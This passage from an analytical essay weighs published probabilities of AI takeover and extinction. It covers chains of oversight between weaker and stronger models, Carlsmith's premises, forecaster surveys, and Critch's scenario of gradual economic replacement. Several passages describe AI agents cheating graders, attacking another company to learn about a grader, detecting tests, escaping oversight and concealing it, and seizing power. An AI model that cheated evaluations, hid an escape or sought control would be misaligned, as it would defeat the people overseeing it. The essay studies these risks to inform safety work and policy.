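| Nanda | AI leads to human extinction | Not stated | None | At least 10% |
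| Jurkovic | "Risk to humanity" | By 2030 | Not stated | 50% |
| Tegmark | People lose control of the Earth | Not stated | A race to superhuman AI | Above 90% |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Everyone dies | Not stated | Somebody builds superintelligence with methods like today's | Near certainty |
| Greenblatt | AI research is fully automatic | By about 2030 or 2031 | None | 50% |

### How soon could it happen?

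Mowshowitz observes that Christiano could have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing. Christiano's deadline is now so short because AI companies are automating their own research. This could lead to what the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965 called an "intelligence explosion", in which each machine designs a better one.

A petition signed by some employees of AI companies, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warns of "a real risk" that automated research will push AI beyond people's ability to understand or control it. The signatories include the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic. The petition gives no probability, so people who put the risk at 2 percent and people who put it at 60 percent could both have signed it.

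The best evidence that the process has begun comes from METR, which evaluates AI models. In a report that Anthropic commissioned, METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores improved as much in the last year as they would previously have improved in two. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI help with research and development, "with substantial uncertainty". Salvaggio (2026) is sceptical in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public, removed the most useful evidence from the published report on the grounds that it might help competitors, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly. Even if the estimate is right, a doubling of speed is far from an explosion.

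Greenblatt argues that the acceleration might become much greater. AI research suits the way companies train their models, because a model can practise by training a smaller model on a few chips and measuring whether the smaller one has improved. Partial progress towards a target can also be measured, which is often not possible in mathematics. Improvements in AI also usually add up without interfering with one another. Greenblatt's median estimate is that once AI systems match the best human researchers, AI will advance by four or five years' worth of progress in one year.

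That would be a remarkable achievement. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, used roughly a thousandth of the computing power that went into Anthropic's Mythos. To make a similar jump in a year without many more chips, AI researchers would have to find better methods that help as much as about a thousandfold increase in computing power.

Patel had long doubted that this speed-up could happen. He suspected that progress depended mostly on more chips and on data from human experts, and he pointed out that AI had settled many specific mathematical questions but had not founded a new field like group theory. Greenblatt replied that machine learning is a shallower subject, in which a good researcher needs a feel for experiments more than deep theory. He conceded that AI systems were then only about as good as mediocre researchers, who are not much help. Patel came away thinking the speed-up was plausible.

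Greenblatt expects full automation of AI research around 2030 or 2031, with AI beating people at every job probably within a year of that. His median date for the second milestone is around 2033, because the medians for two uncertain events can be further apart than the expected gap between them. His timetable is slower than Christiano's, but they disagree less than it seems, since a one-third chance of superintelligence within a year still leaves a two-thirds chance that it takes longer, and someone whose median is 2033 may also see some chance of 2027.

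### Would people control what came out?

Fast progress is dangerous only if methods of control do not keep up. Tegmark's high estimate comes from considering a common plan for keeping up, in which people use a trusted AI system to oversee a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. In 2025, Tegmark and colleagues tested how well weaker models could oversee stronger ones in several games. They found that oversight became less reliable as the gap in ability grew, and would often fail even under favourable assumptions.

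Small weaknesses in oversight matter because each system in the chain depends on the one before. If oversight works 90 percent of the time at each of ten steps, it works at all ten only 35 percent of the time. For a 90 percent chance of success overall, it has to work about 99 percent of the time at each step. If it works about 79 percent of the time at each step, the overall chance of failure is 90 percent, which is roughly Tegmark's figure.

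The arithmetic assumes that no failure can be corrected. People might notice a failure at the third step, stop that system, as AISI and OpenAI stopped their agents in July, and try again from the second system. But if developers are racing, they may not go back, and a system that has escaped oversight may conceal its escape. Tegmark's figure is explicitly about a race, so it does not apply if developers can take their time.

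Christiano is also unimpressed by the available methods. He thinks better graders and fewer opportunities to cheat will help for the next few generations of models, but he gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will work out a solution during the intelligence explosion. Several mediocre approaches could still protect people well together if they failed for different reasons. But if they all needed people to judge work beyond human understanding, they would probably fail at the same time, like AI checkers with a shared blind spot.

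Patel and Greenblatt also argued about whether the cheating in the Hugging Face incident would lead to a takeover if the agents were far more capable. A much stronger system might find that the surest way to keep getting good marks is to control whoever awards them. In July, the agents took a small step in that direction when they attacked another company to learn about a grader. This weakens the reassuring reading of the incident, which is that agents that wanted only a good mark had no use for the rest of the world.

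### Six premises multiplied together

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* was the most careful early attempt to calculate the risk. It split the argument that disaster will occur by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. Multiplying these gives the probability that all six are true. The last column in the table uses higher figures to show how much the result depends on them.

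| Premise | Carlsmith in 2021 | Higher figures |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that plans, understands its situation and beats the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking | 65% | 95% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 95% |
| A safe version is much harder to build than one that looks attractive but seeks power in unintended ways | 40% | 60% |
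| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 75% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 60% |
| This is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 95% |
| **All six** | **about 5%** | **about 23%** |

None of the higher figures is outlandish, but together they make disaster more than four times as likely. Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 percent the following year.

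Events have largely borne out the first two premises. By late 2026, companies were selling agents that plan over many steps, often detect when somebody is testing them, and find software flaws that human experts had missed. Changing only these two figures to 95 percent raises the result from 5 to about 9 percent. The rest of the increase to 23 percent depends on premises that are still unsettled.

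The third is the hardest to settle. In AISI's 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 often attacked outsiders while Claude Opus 5.5 never did, so developers can build a useful model without this fault. It is unclear whether they could do the same with a superintelligence. The fourth is also far from true, since the damage in July came nowhere near a trillion dollars.

Carlsmith's method lets a critic point to the exact number they reject, but it can also make the final estimate too low. Six premises at 80 percent each multiply to 26 percent, and ten multiply to 11 percent, so an author can make any disaster look unlikely by dividing the story into more steps and giving each a slightly cautious probability. Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy". People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have already come true. Someone estimating the fifth premise should picture a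 world in which AI has just done a trillion dollars of damage despite everyone's precautions. In that world, 40 percent might seem low, though the damage could also frighten governments into acting.

The six premises also describe only one route to disaster. A figure like Carlsmith's leaves out others, such as wars between people whose AI systems obey them, so it would underestimate the total risk from AI even if every number in it were correct. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a 2021 discussion of such estimates, makes a similar point about an earlier poll that covered only extinction caused by superintelligent AI.

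### Starting from disaster

Yudkowsky and Soares instead take disaster as the expected result of building superintelligence and ask what would prevent it. Someone who accepts MIRI's argument about goals and power will want a specific reason to expect survival, not just uncertainty about one step in the argument.

Multiplying the probabilities of the conditions for survival can be as misleading as doing so for the conditions for disaster. Suppose that six things have to go right for people to survive, and that each has an 80 percent chance. Survival then has a probability of 26 percent and disaster 74 percent. If the six things were instead requirements for disaster, the same cautious estimates would make disaster look unlikely, at 26 percent.

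The risk depends heavily on whether humanity needs every safeguard to work or only one. If three independent safeguards each have an even chance of working, the chance of disaster is 12.5 percent when any one is enough and 87.5 percent when all three are necessary. Optimists tend to see training, monitoring and shutdown as successive barriers, any of which could stop a dangerous system. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that a superintelligence could get past every barrier designed by people less intelligent than itself, so the barriers would all fail for the same reason.

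Choosing a starting point partly means choosing who has to prove their case. Engineers who want to open a bridge have to show that it is safe, and the public does not have to prove otherwise. By that standard, it is fair to demand evidence of safety before anyone builds a superintelligence. But a lack of proof that a bridge is safe does not make its collapse 95 percent likely, so the argument from default is a much stronger reason for caution than a basis for estimating probabilities.

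### Why forecasters gave low estimates

The best-known low figures come from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. The participants were 89 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events over months or a few years, and 80 experts on threats to humanity. They wrote forecasts, argued in teams for several months and revised their answers. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3 percent. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were about 2 and 12 percent.

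These forecasters had good reasons for their low numbers. It would be very hard to kill everyone, including people on remote islands. Predictions of the end of the world have a poor record, and societies usually respond to dangers once they become visible. But the 0.38 percent is not an estimate of loss of control, because an AI takeover that left people alive would not have counted as extinction.

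A later project by the same institute tested whether the two sides disagreed only because they had not listened to each other. It paid 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics to spend about eight weeks discussing it. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. But for a broader range of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the worried group's median was 40 percent and the sceptics' was 30 percent. The sceptics mostly doubted that anything so drastic would happen this century.

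The forecasters of 2022 did badly at predicting the speed of AI progress. On average, superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6 percent. AI systems reached it in July 2025. This is only one question, and someone can underestimate AI's ability without underestimating its danger. But people who expected powerful AI to arrive late in the century had less reason to expect a disaster before the end of it.

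In 2022 the superforecasters were more sceptical than the experts about AI progress, but they now expect one software milestone sooner than the experts do. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the institute asked in the spring of 2026 when AI would succeed 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median superforecaster gave this an even chance of happening by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the public by 2037.

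Even these forecasts may underestimate how fast AI is improving. When the survey began in April, the best model could handle tasks of about an hour and a half at that success rate. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, a little more than double. If that pace continued, AI would reach eight hours around the autumn of 2027, so the experts' date of 2030 implies that progress will slow sharply after 2026.

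### What do AI researchers think?

AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers on these questions in 2016 and each year from 2022 to 2024. In 2023, it asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Half of the respondents put the chance at 5 percent or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

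About 20,000 researchers were invited and 2,778 took part, or about one in seven. If worried people were more likely to answer, the survey exaggerates the concern. The respondents who gave a probability of at least 5 percent make up about 7 percent of everyone invited, so as many as 93 percent of those invited could disagree with them. Those who did not respond could equally well be more worried than those who did, and the survey alone cannot rule out either possibility.

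Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among those who declined to take the survey. He told Scientific American that many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk. The survey's lead author replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that critics underestimate how robust the method is because they misunderstand it.

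The answers suggest that wording matters. The median estimate was 5 percent among respondents asked about the chance of such a catastrophe from AI in general, and 10 percent among those asked about the chance that it would happen because people could not control advanced AI. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. Mentioning a cause probably made the catastrophe easier to imagine.

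In another survey, respondents could name whatever worried them most about AI. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only about 3 percent named an existential threat, although a larger group worried about controlling or aligning advanced AI. Most were concerned about how people use the technology today. This is consistent with the AI Impacts result, because a researcher can believe that AI has a 5 percent chance of ending civilisation and still worry more about surveillance, which is already happening.

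Opinion may have shifted since. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. We can infer little from this about how likely they think a disaster is, because a 2 percent risk of extinction, or fear for people's jobs, could be enough to make someone want a slowdown.

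In *AI and the Future of National Security*, a 2026 survey of national security experts, 33 percent expected AI to be operating beyond human control within ten years, with no way for people to regain it. Forty percent saw at least a 5 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing 10 million or more people by 2050. Of those who gave both their estimate of the risk of catastrophe and the level they considered acceptable, 61 percent put the risk at or above that level.

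The people most familiar with the arguments tend to give the highest estimates of the risk. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers concerned with AI safety and other existential risks gave a median probability of 25 percent for human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. They have thought about the question more than most computer scientists, but many of them chose their work because they already considered the risk high. The same selection problem affects the employees whose warnings made news in the autumn. Their access to unreleased models is a good reason to listen to them, but it gives them no special knowledge of how governments would respond to a crisis.

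### Can anyone estimate such a probability?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that probabilities of AI extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. They considered three ways to estimate such a probability. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from the records of millions of similar drivers, but there are no past cases of people building superintelligence. Astronomers can calculate the risk of an asteroid strike from the laws of motion, but no comparable theory exists for AI. That leaves personal judgement, and they think putting a number on a judgement makes it look more rigorous than it is.

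The lack of a theory is a serious problem. Tegmark named his probability of losing control the "Compton constant" after Arthur Compton, a physicist on the first atomic bomb project. Compton reportedly accepted the test after calculations based on known physics put the chance of igniting the atmosphere at a few in a million at most. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) argues that researchers don't even have clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes of AI systems building better AI systems.

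A forecaster's record does not help much here either. Suppose one person puts the risk of takeover next year at 10 percent and another at 1 percent. The first gives a safe year a 90 percent chance and the second gives it 99 percent, so a safe year raises the second person's credibility relative to the first by a factor of only 1.1. If both repeated their forecasts for ten years and nothing happened, that factor would rise only to about 2.6. If a takeover did happen, there might be nobody left to check the forecasts. Superforecasters earned their reputation by predicting common events over short periods, and that skill may not extend to a rare event without precedent.

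Narayanan and Kapoor do not conclude that the risk is zero. They prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of views, and oppose drastic restrictions that only a high probability could justify. But governments still have to choose, and one that permits the development of superintelligence is acting as if the risk were acceptable, whether or not any official states a probability. Stating one at least lets others ask how it was reached, as Carlsmith's premises do.

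The criticism undermines precise figures most, because nobody has good grounds for preferring 9 percent to 14 percent. The grounds for rejecting the extremes are better. A probability below one in a thousand for this century requires great confidence that at least one step in the argument will fail, even though developers admit they have no method for aligning superintelligence. A probability above 95 percent requires similar confidence that every remedy will fail, including a decision not to build superintelligence. The evidence does little to narrow the range between those limits.

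### Why the figures cannot be averaged

Averaging the published estimates would not give a meaningful probability, because they cover different outcomes, periods and conditions. Christiano's 10 percent is for a takeover in one year, Hubinger's 10 percent is for the death of everyone in ten years, and Tegmark's 90 percent applies only if developers race to build superhuman AI.

The period an estimate covers makes a large difference. A steady risk of 1 percent a year adds up to about 10 percent over a decade, roughly Hubinger's minimum, while a risk of 10 percent a year would add up to 65 percent. Christiano does not predict that his figure for the coming year will hold in later years, but the two estimates are still further apart than they look.

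A condition can change an estimate just as much. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert expects the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to stay roughly the same until 2040. But if AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees about a 25 percent chance that the number rises to at least four, which would require two of today's large democracies to become authoritarian. Similarly, Tegmark's 90 percent assumes the race he describes. Someone who thinks that race has a 30 percent chance of happening would put the risk from this route at 27 percent, and would then add the risk from a world without such a race.

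The studies define "catastrophe" differently. The national security survey required at least 10 million deaths, while the 2022 tournament required the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, also counts financial losses. It first set the minimum loss at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion after a trial run because existing estimates of the damage from AI already exceeded $10 billion. The share of experts who expect an event also doesn't show how likely the others think it is. In the national security survey, 33 percent expect AI to escape control within ten years, but the rest might consider it impossible or give it a 45 percent chance.

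Christiano's estimates in a short 2023 post show how much the choice of event matters. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent. He gave a 20 percent chance that most people would die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, whether or not AI systems had taken over, and a 46 percent chance that humanity would somehow have irreversibly damaged its future in that period. The last figure was more than twice the first because it included the many ways people could do such damage without any AI taking power.

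## Is interaction between competing systems the larger danger?

Andrew Critch has made the clearest claim that competition in a world full of AI systems is more dangerous than losing control of one of them. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (October 2024), he gave humanity about a 15 percent chance of surviving the development of AI. He estimated a 35 percent chance of extinction from people losing control of one of the first AGI systems, and a 50 percent chance from a slower process in which competing industries gradually stop needing people.

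### Critch's figures

| Outcome | Chance | When it becomes unavoidable | When the last people die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction after losing control of an early AGI system | 35% | By 2030 for 28 of the 35 points | Before 2040 |
| Extinction as industry gradually replaces people | 50% | Between 2030 and 2040 for 40 of the 50 points | Between 2040 and 2050 |
| Survival | 15% | – | – |

Critch's 50 percent estimate for extinction through gradual replacement understates how dangerous he thinks the process is, because it can cause extinction only if people keep control of the early systems. He gives humanity a 65 percent chance of doing that. Together, these estimates imply that if people do keep control, they still have about a 77 percent chance (50/65) of dying out through gradual replacement.

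Critch starts by dividing the economy into two parts. Mining, construction, manufacturing, freight and utilities can serve machines as well as people, while health care, farming, education and entertainment serve only people. Critch expects that once AI can do every job, the first group will crowd out the second, as in the Production Web, until pollution, exhausted resources, armed conflict or some mixture of these kills everyone.

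The new element since 2021 is that some people would let this happen. Critch expects 1 to 10 percent of humanity to tolerate it, and calls their attitude "successionism", the acceptance of machines as humanity's successors. Some would care more about their own goals, as tobacco executives do when they profit from making others ill. Others think humanity deserves to disappear, see AI systems as its children, or might give up anything for an artificial lover. After talking to hundreds of colleagues in the field, Critch thought that more than 1 percent of AI developers, and perhaps 10 percent, accepted human extinction for the sake of some other goal.

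This gives him a better answer to Christiano's objection that a company's AI would protect its shareholders if it were aligned with them. An AI system could obey its owner perfectly and still help destroy humanity if the owner did not mind.

It is less clear how such a small minority would prevail. Suppose, using invented figures, that successionists own 5 percent of the economy, and that their automated firms grow by 30 percent a year while everything else grows by 3 percent. They would own about 14 percent of the economy after five years and more than half after 13. A small group could therefore become dominant within roughly the period Critch has in mind. But everyone else would have most of the money, votes and soldiers for the first decade, and most of them would strongly oppose an outcome that killed them. For Critch's forecast to come true, they would have to notice too late or fail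 to agree on a response. His estimate of the minority's size also comes from conversations with AI developers, who may be quite unlike other people.

### Which cases count as which?

Some disasters would fit both of Critch's categories. For example, an AI system might escape control and then build an economy that has no room for people. When a reader asked about this, Critch said he counts such cases in the 35 percent, because people could no longer prevent their extinction after the escape. The 50 percent covers only worlds in which no early system escapes, so he can add the two figures without counting anything twice.

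This rule assigns every mixed case to loss of control, and gradual replacement still has the larger share. The rule also hides some of the effects of competition. If a developer skips a test because a rival is close behind, and its system then escapes and kills everyone, the disaster counts toward the 35 percent for loss of control, even though a race between developers helped to cause it.

However, much of Critch's 50 percent figure concerns what people and companies do with obedient machines, and what they allow to happen to farmland and hospitals, so it doesn't measure multi-agent risk alone. AI systems that trade with each other would speed up the process, but Critch does not estimate how much of the danger would disappear if they never interacted. His figures support the claim that a competitive, automated economy is more dangerous than one escaped system, but they are weaker support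 for the narrower claim that the main danger lies in how AI systems interact.

Critch does not appear to have published revised figures since 2024. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes ways in which AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans, and presents them as possibilities that people can work to avoid. Critch likewise asked readers of the 2024 forecast to change the probability if they could. But the forecast is one person's judgement, with no published calculation behind the figures of 35 and 50.

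### Would a takeover come first?

MIRI's argument implies that losing control of a single system is the larger danger. If the first superintelligence takes over, there will be no later period in which companies slowly automate people out of the economy, however serious that danger would have been.

Critch's figures show how much the comparison depends on the chance of losing control of the early systems. Suppose he is right that people who keep control of those systems still face a 77 percent risk of gradual extinction. If the chance of losing control early is 35 percent, gradual extinction is the larger danger, at 50 percent. If the chance of losing control early is 60 percent, the risk of gradual extinction falls to 31 percent, even though the assumptions about the economy are the same. The two risks are equal when the chance of losing control early is about 43 percent. Someone who puts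 that chance at 95 percent, as MIRI's leaders might, can assign at most 5 percent to all other catastrophes combined.

One reader of Critch's post doubted that there would be time for gradual replacement. Machines able to run a whole economy would probably also be able to design terrible weapons, and somebody might use those, deliberately or by accident, long before the replacement was complete. Critch agreed in part. He thinks that if everyone is dead by 2035, the most likely reason is that people lost control of an AI system, and that his slower process would take until the 2040s.

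The ranking therefore depends on the period. Up to 2030, Critch gives loss of control 28 points and gradual replacement no more than 10. For the following decade, he gives gradual replacement 40 points, which leaves at most 7 for loss of control.

*Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics*, a 2024 page by AI Impacts, accepts that competition often makes everyone worse off and that AI could aggravate this. For example, a company under pressure might use AI to find a pesticide that works better but whose harm is harder to trace. But the page notes that such harm is a long way from extinction, and AI Impacts knows of no case in which competition had so bad a result. AI might also make competition less destructive, for instance by giving rivals better information about who is ahead.

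The lack of a precedent is a fair objection to Critch's 50 percent, but a takeover by a superintelligence has no precedent either. A more useful point is that competition has many moderate outcomes, such as a price war or a polluted river, which are bad but not permanent. An AI system that had seized decisive power would leave people much less chance to recover, so takeovers could account for a larger share of permanent disasters even if they were rarer.

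### What surveys can and cannot compare

In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They published the results the following year as *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. They had asked respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimate how likely it was that each of five scenarios had happened.

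| Scenario | Number of AI systems | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | One | A system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world |
| Influence-seeking AI | Several | Training accidentally teaches the systems to seek influence, and people lose all of theirs |
| Easy-to-measure goals | Several | The systems pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people care about |
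| War | Any | AI contributes to a war between people that becomes an existential catastrophe |
| Misuse | Any | Somebody deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe |

The median answer was between 10 and 12.5 percent for each scenario, and 20 percent for "other scenarios". These answers can support different rankings, depending on how the scenarios are grouped. The first three scenarios all involve misaligned AI, and the median respondent gave them 50 percent in total. (The median total can be higher than the sum of the separate medians.) By that measure, misalignment accounts for about half of the danger. But only the "Superintelligence" scenario clearly involves a single system, and its median was 12.5 percent at most.

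Respondents also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. Each scenario had at least one respondent who gave it a probability of 70 percent or more. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 (random guessing) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair dice roll). More than two-thirds had lowered their estimate for the "Superintelligence" scenario since entering the field, possibly because they had come to think something else would happen first. The survey was done before companies sold AI agents, so it is mainly useful as history.

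*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study of 272 experts, provides a newer comparison. In late 2025, the experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe by 2030. The estimates were 16.6 percent for competition between developers or states and about 17 percent for misalignment if governments and companies took no new measures, and 7 and 9 percent with practical and affordable precautions. The uncertainty around the 16.6 percent alone runs from 12 to almost 22 percent, so the study gives no reason to rank either risk above the other.

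The categories the experts rated also overlap, which makes them hard to use for this comparison. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, reproduces the definitions from the same list, which has separate entries for misalignment, multi-agent risk and competition between developers. The danger described under competition is that developers release unsafe systems, and one of those could be a misaligned system that escapes. An expert could reasonably count that disaster under either misalignment or competition. Experts also rated only the risks they knew about, so the figures for different risks come from different groups of experts.

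The overall chance of a catastrophe depends on how much the risks overlap, so such figures cannot simply be added together. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If 18 such risks were independent and each had exactly a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent. If they were 18 descriptions of the same few events, it could be as low as 10 percent. The experts did not estimate the combined chance, and the outcomes are probably correlated, according to the study.

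Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models a similar question. Each model had to choose the most likely main cause of human extinction or a comparable loss of power. The models chose the difficulty of controlling AI in 88 percent of answers and an AI race in 10 percent. The race option was broad and included automated wars, companies handing over control to AI, and evolution among AI systems.

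Kauk cautions that the models' judgements are not independent, since the models probably repeat what people have written. Almost a fifth of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. The result is good evidence that people have written more about escaped AI than about competition. Critch would expect this imbalance because he considers the slower danger neglected, so it does not count against his view.

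### Sudden blows and slow decline

Some philosophers classify the dangers by how disaster develops. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls a risk "decisive" if it is an abrupt event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. A risk is "accumulative" if many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

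Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative kind with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch everyone. Then a cyberattack that uses AI shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, and people who no longer trust the news or their leaders riot instead of cooperating. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Civilisation ends, though a healthier society might have survived the attack.

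One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected than any earlier one, and cites how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. This explains how a collapse could reach everywhere, but it does not show that the damage would be permanent. Most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years.

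Decisive and accumulative risks do not correspond neatly to single-system and multi-agent risks. The Flash War is sudden but requires two opposing systems. In Kasirzadeh's story, much of the harm comes from people who use AI to spy, deceive or attack, and that harm would occur even if the AI systems never interacted. Evidence that slow decline is more dangerous than sudden catastrophe would therefore not establish that interaction between AI systems is more dangerous than losing control of a single one.

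Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, explains in more detail how separate harms could add up to more than their sum. A polycrisis is a group of crises that make one another worse. Bales thinks AI might cause one by reducing society's ability to respond to problems in general:

- Inequality and unemployment could turn people against their governments.
- Repeated cyberattacks could exhaust the officials and engineers who deal with them, much as COVID-19 left British hospitals with little spare capacity.
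- Rich people could buy protection from the damage and lose interest in repairing it.
- Disinformation could prevent voters from agreeing on what had gone wrong.

Each of these would make every other problem harder to solve. Bales starts by assuming that many people and institutions share power, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI system seeks unlimited resources. These assumptions exclude the usual takeover story, at least initially.

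Yet a takeover is one of the three endings he considers, along with extreme concentration of power and a world run by competing AI systems that nobody steers. An AI system that already manages much of an economy needs less skill to seize the rest, and takes a smaller risk in trying. A divided and exhausted society would also be slower to notice and stop it. Competition between AI systems and their owners could therefore make it easier for one system to escape control, and the resulting disaster would count as both a failure of interaction and a loss of control of a single system.

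Bales aims only to show that a polycrisis is plausible enough to study, and he deliberately focuses on what could go wrong. He acknowledges that crises can also help, because a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms, and that the balance between the two effects is unknown. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, dependence on AI can weaken protection against a sudden catastrophe, and a catastrophe can speed up the loss of human power.

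### Why shares of blame need not add up

Suppose a drunk driver crashes on an icy road, and either a sober driver or a dry road would have prevented the crash entirely. It then makes no sense to ask what percentage of the crash each factor caused and expect the answers to add up to 100.

Weak alignment and a race between developers can combine in the same way. The chances of disaster below are invented. Good alignment here means that AI systems reliably do what their developers intend.

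| | Weak alignment | Good alignment |
|---|---|---|
| **Developers race** | 40% | 20% |
| **Developers do not race** | 15% | 3% |

In the worst case, the risk is 40 percent. Ending the race alone reduces it by 25 points, to 15 percent, and improving alignment alone reduces it by 20 points, to 20 percent. Doing both reduces it by 37 points, to 3 percent, so the combined reduction is smaller than the 45 points that the separate reductions add up to.

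The missing 8 points come from disasters that need both causes, such as a misaligned system that a developer would have caught with more time. Either improvement prevents these disasters, so adding the two reductions in risk counts them twice.

The credit each improvement gets depends on which comes first. If ending the race comes first, it saves 25 points and better alignment then saves another 12. If better alignment comes first, it saves 20 points and ending the race then saves another 17. Averaging the two orders would credit 21 points to ending the race and 16 to better alignment, which add up to 37. This is a reasonable convention, but another would be just as consistent with the facts.

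The table is about competition between developers, so even a firm answer would not settle whether interaction between AI systems is the larger danger. Some of the 25 points that disappear without the race would come from wars between obedient systems, and others from a single system built in a hurry.

When one danger follows another, the error runs in the opposite direction. Eliminating Critch's 35 percent risk of early loss of control would still leave humanity facing the 77 percent risk of extinction through gradual replacement, so its chance of survival would rise only from 15 to 23 percent, a gain of 8 points. Eliminating gradual replacement alone would raise it to 65 percent, a gain of 50 points. Eliminating both would raise it to 100 percent, a gain of 85 points, 27 more than the separate gains combined. By this measure, gradual replacement is about six times as important as early loss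 of control, although Critch's original figures for the two were only 50 and 35 percent.

Reducing one danger can increase another. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) points out that nobody can use an AGI to set up a dictatorship unless it does what they want. Better alignment with its operators could therefore make a takeover by AI less likely and a takeover by people more likely. The paper treats this trade-off as something that depends on circumstances and needs evidence, not as logically unavoidable. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that if people learned that a takeover by misaligned AI was unrealistic, catastrophic misuse might become more likely.

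### What a ranking would have to specify

A useful ranking of the two dangers has to be for a specific outcome and period. Interaction between AI systems may well be the likelier cause of a $100 billion loss by 2030, since markets and networks already offer many opportunities for one. Even then, it would not necessarily be the likelier cause of human extinction by 2100. The ranking also has to be for specific conditions, including whether developers are racing and how well they can align their systems, because the same danger can be large in one cell of the table above and small in another.

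Some catastrophes could involve both interaction between AI systems and loss of control of a single one. Suppose two companies race, one of them releases a misaligned system, and that system takes power by exploiting a conflict between other AI systems. Critch would call this loss of control, a historian might blame the race, and Hammond and colleagues would probably call it a multi-agent failure. Each label is defensible, but anyone comparing the risks has to apply one of them throughout. They should also specify whether removing the danger means stopping AI systems from interacting or stopping companies from competing.

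The purpose of the ranking also matters, because the larger danger is not always the better one to work on. It may be harder to reduce, or plenty of people may already be working on it. When 59 leaders and thinkers on existential risk gave their views in February 2026, 73 percent wanted more effort to go into preventing people from using AI to seize power. On average, they leaned slightly towards less effort on preventing takeover by misaligned AI. Their answers concerned where extra effort should go, so they do not show which danger these people considered larger.

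Critch draws the same distinction in his own work. In 2024 he was spending one to one and a half days a week on the control problem, which he considered more urgent but less neglected. He spent most of the rest of the week on a health care company that he hoped would help keep the human economy alive. Someone could accept all of his probabilities and still decide to work on loss of control until 2030.

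## Do the same remedies work for both dangers?

Some remedies change the AI models, some change how agents deal with one another, and some change how fast developers move or how many of them there are. A remedy that works well against one danger may do nothing about the other or make it worse.

| Remedy | Loss of control of a single system | Harm from interaction between AI systems | Race between developers |
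|---|---|---|---|
| Better alignment of each model with its owner | Helps directly | Leaves conflicts between owners in place | Little effect |
| A shutdown switch at each developer | Helps until the system has spread | Helps only if developers act together | Little effect |
| Identifiers, records, speed limits and liability for agents | Makes a runaway agent easier to trace | Helps directly | Little effect |
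| A verified pause in training | Gains time | Leaves existing agents at work | Suspends it |
| A single joint project | Leaves fewer places for a mistake, but no rival to notice it | Leaves fewer rival systems | Ends it |
| Many developers | Leaves more places for a mistake | Creates more rival systems | Intensifies it |

### Better models, and a switch to stop them

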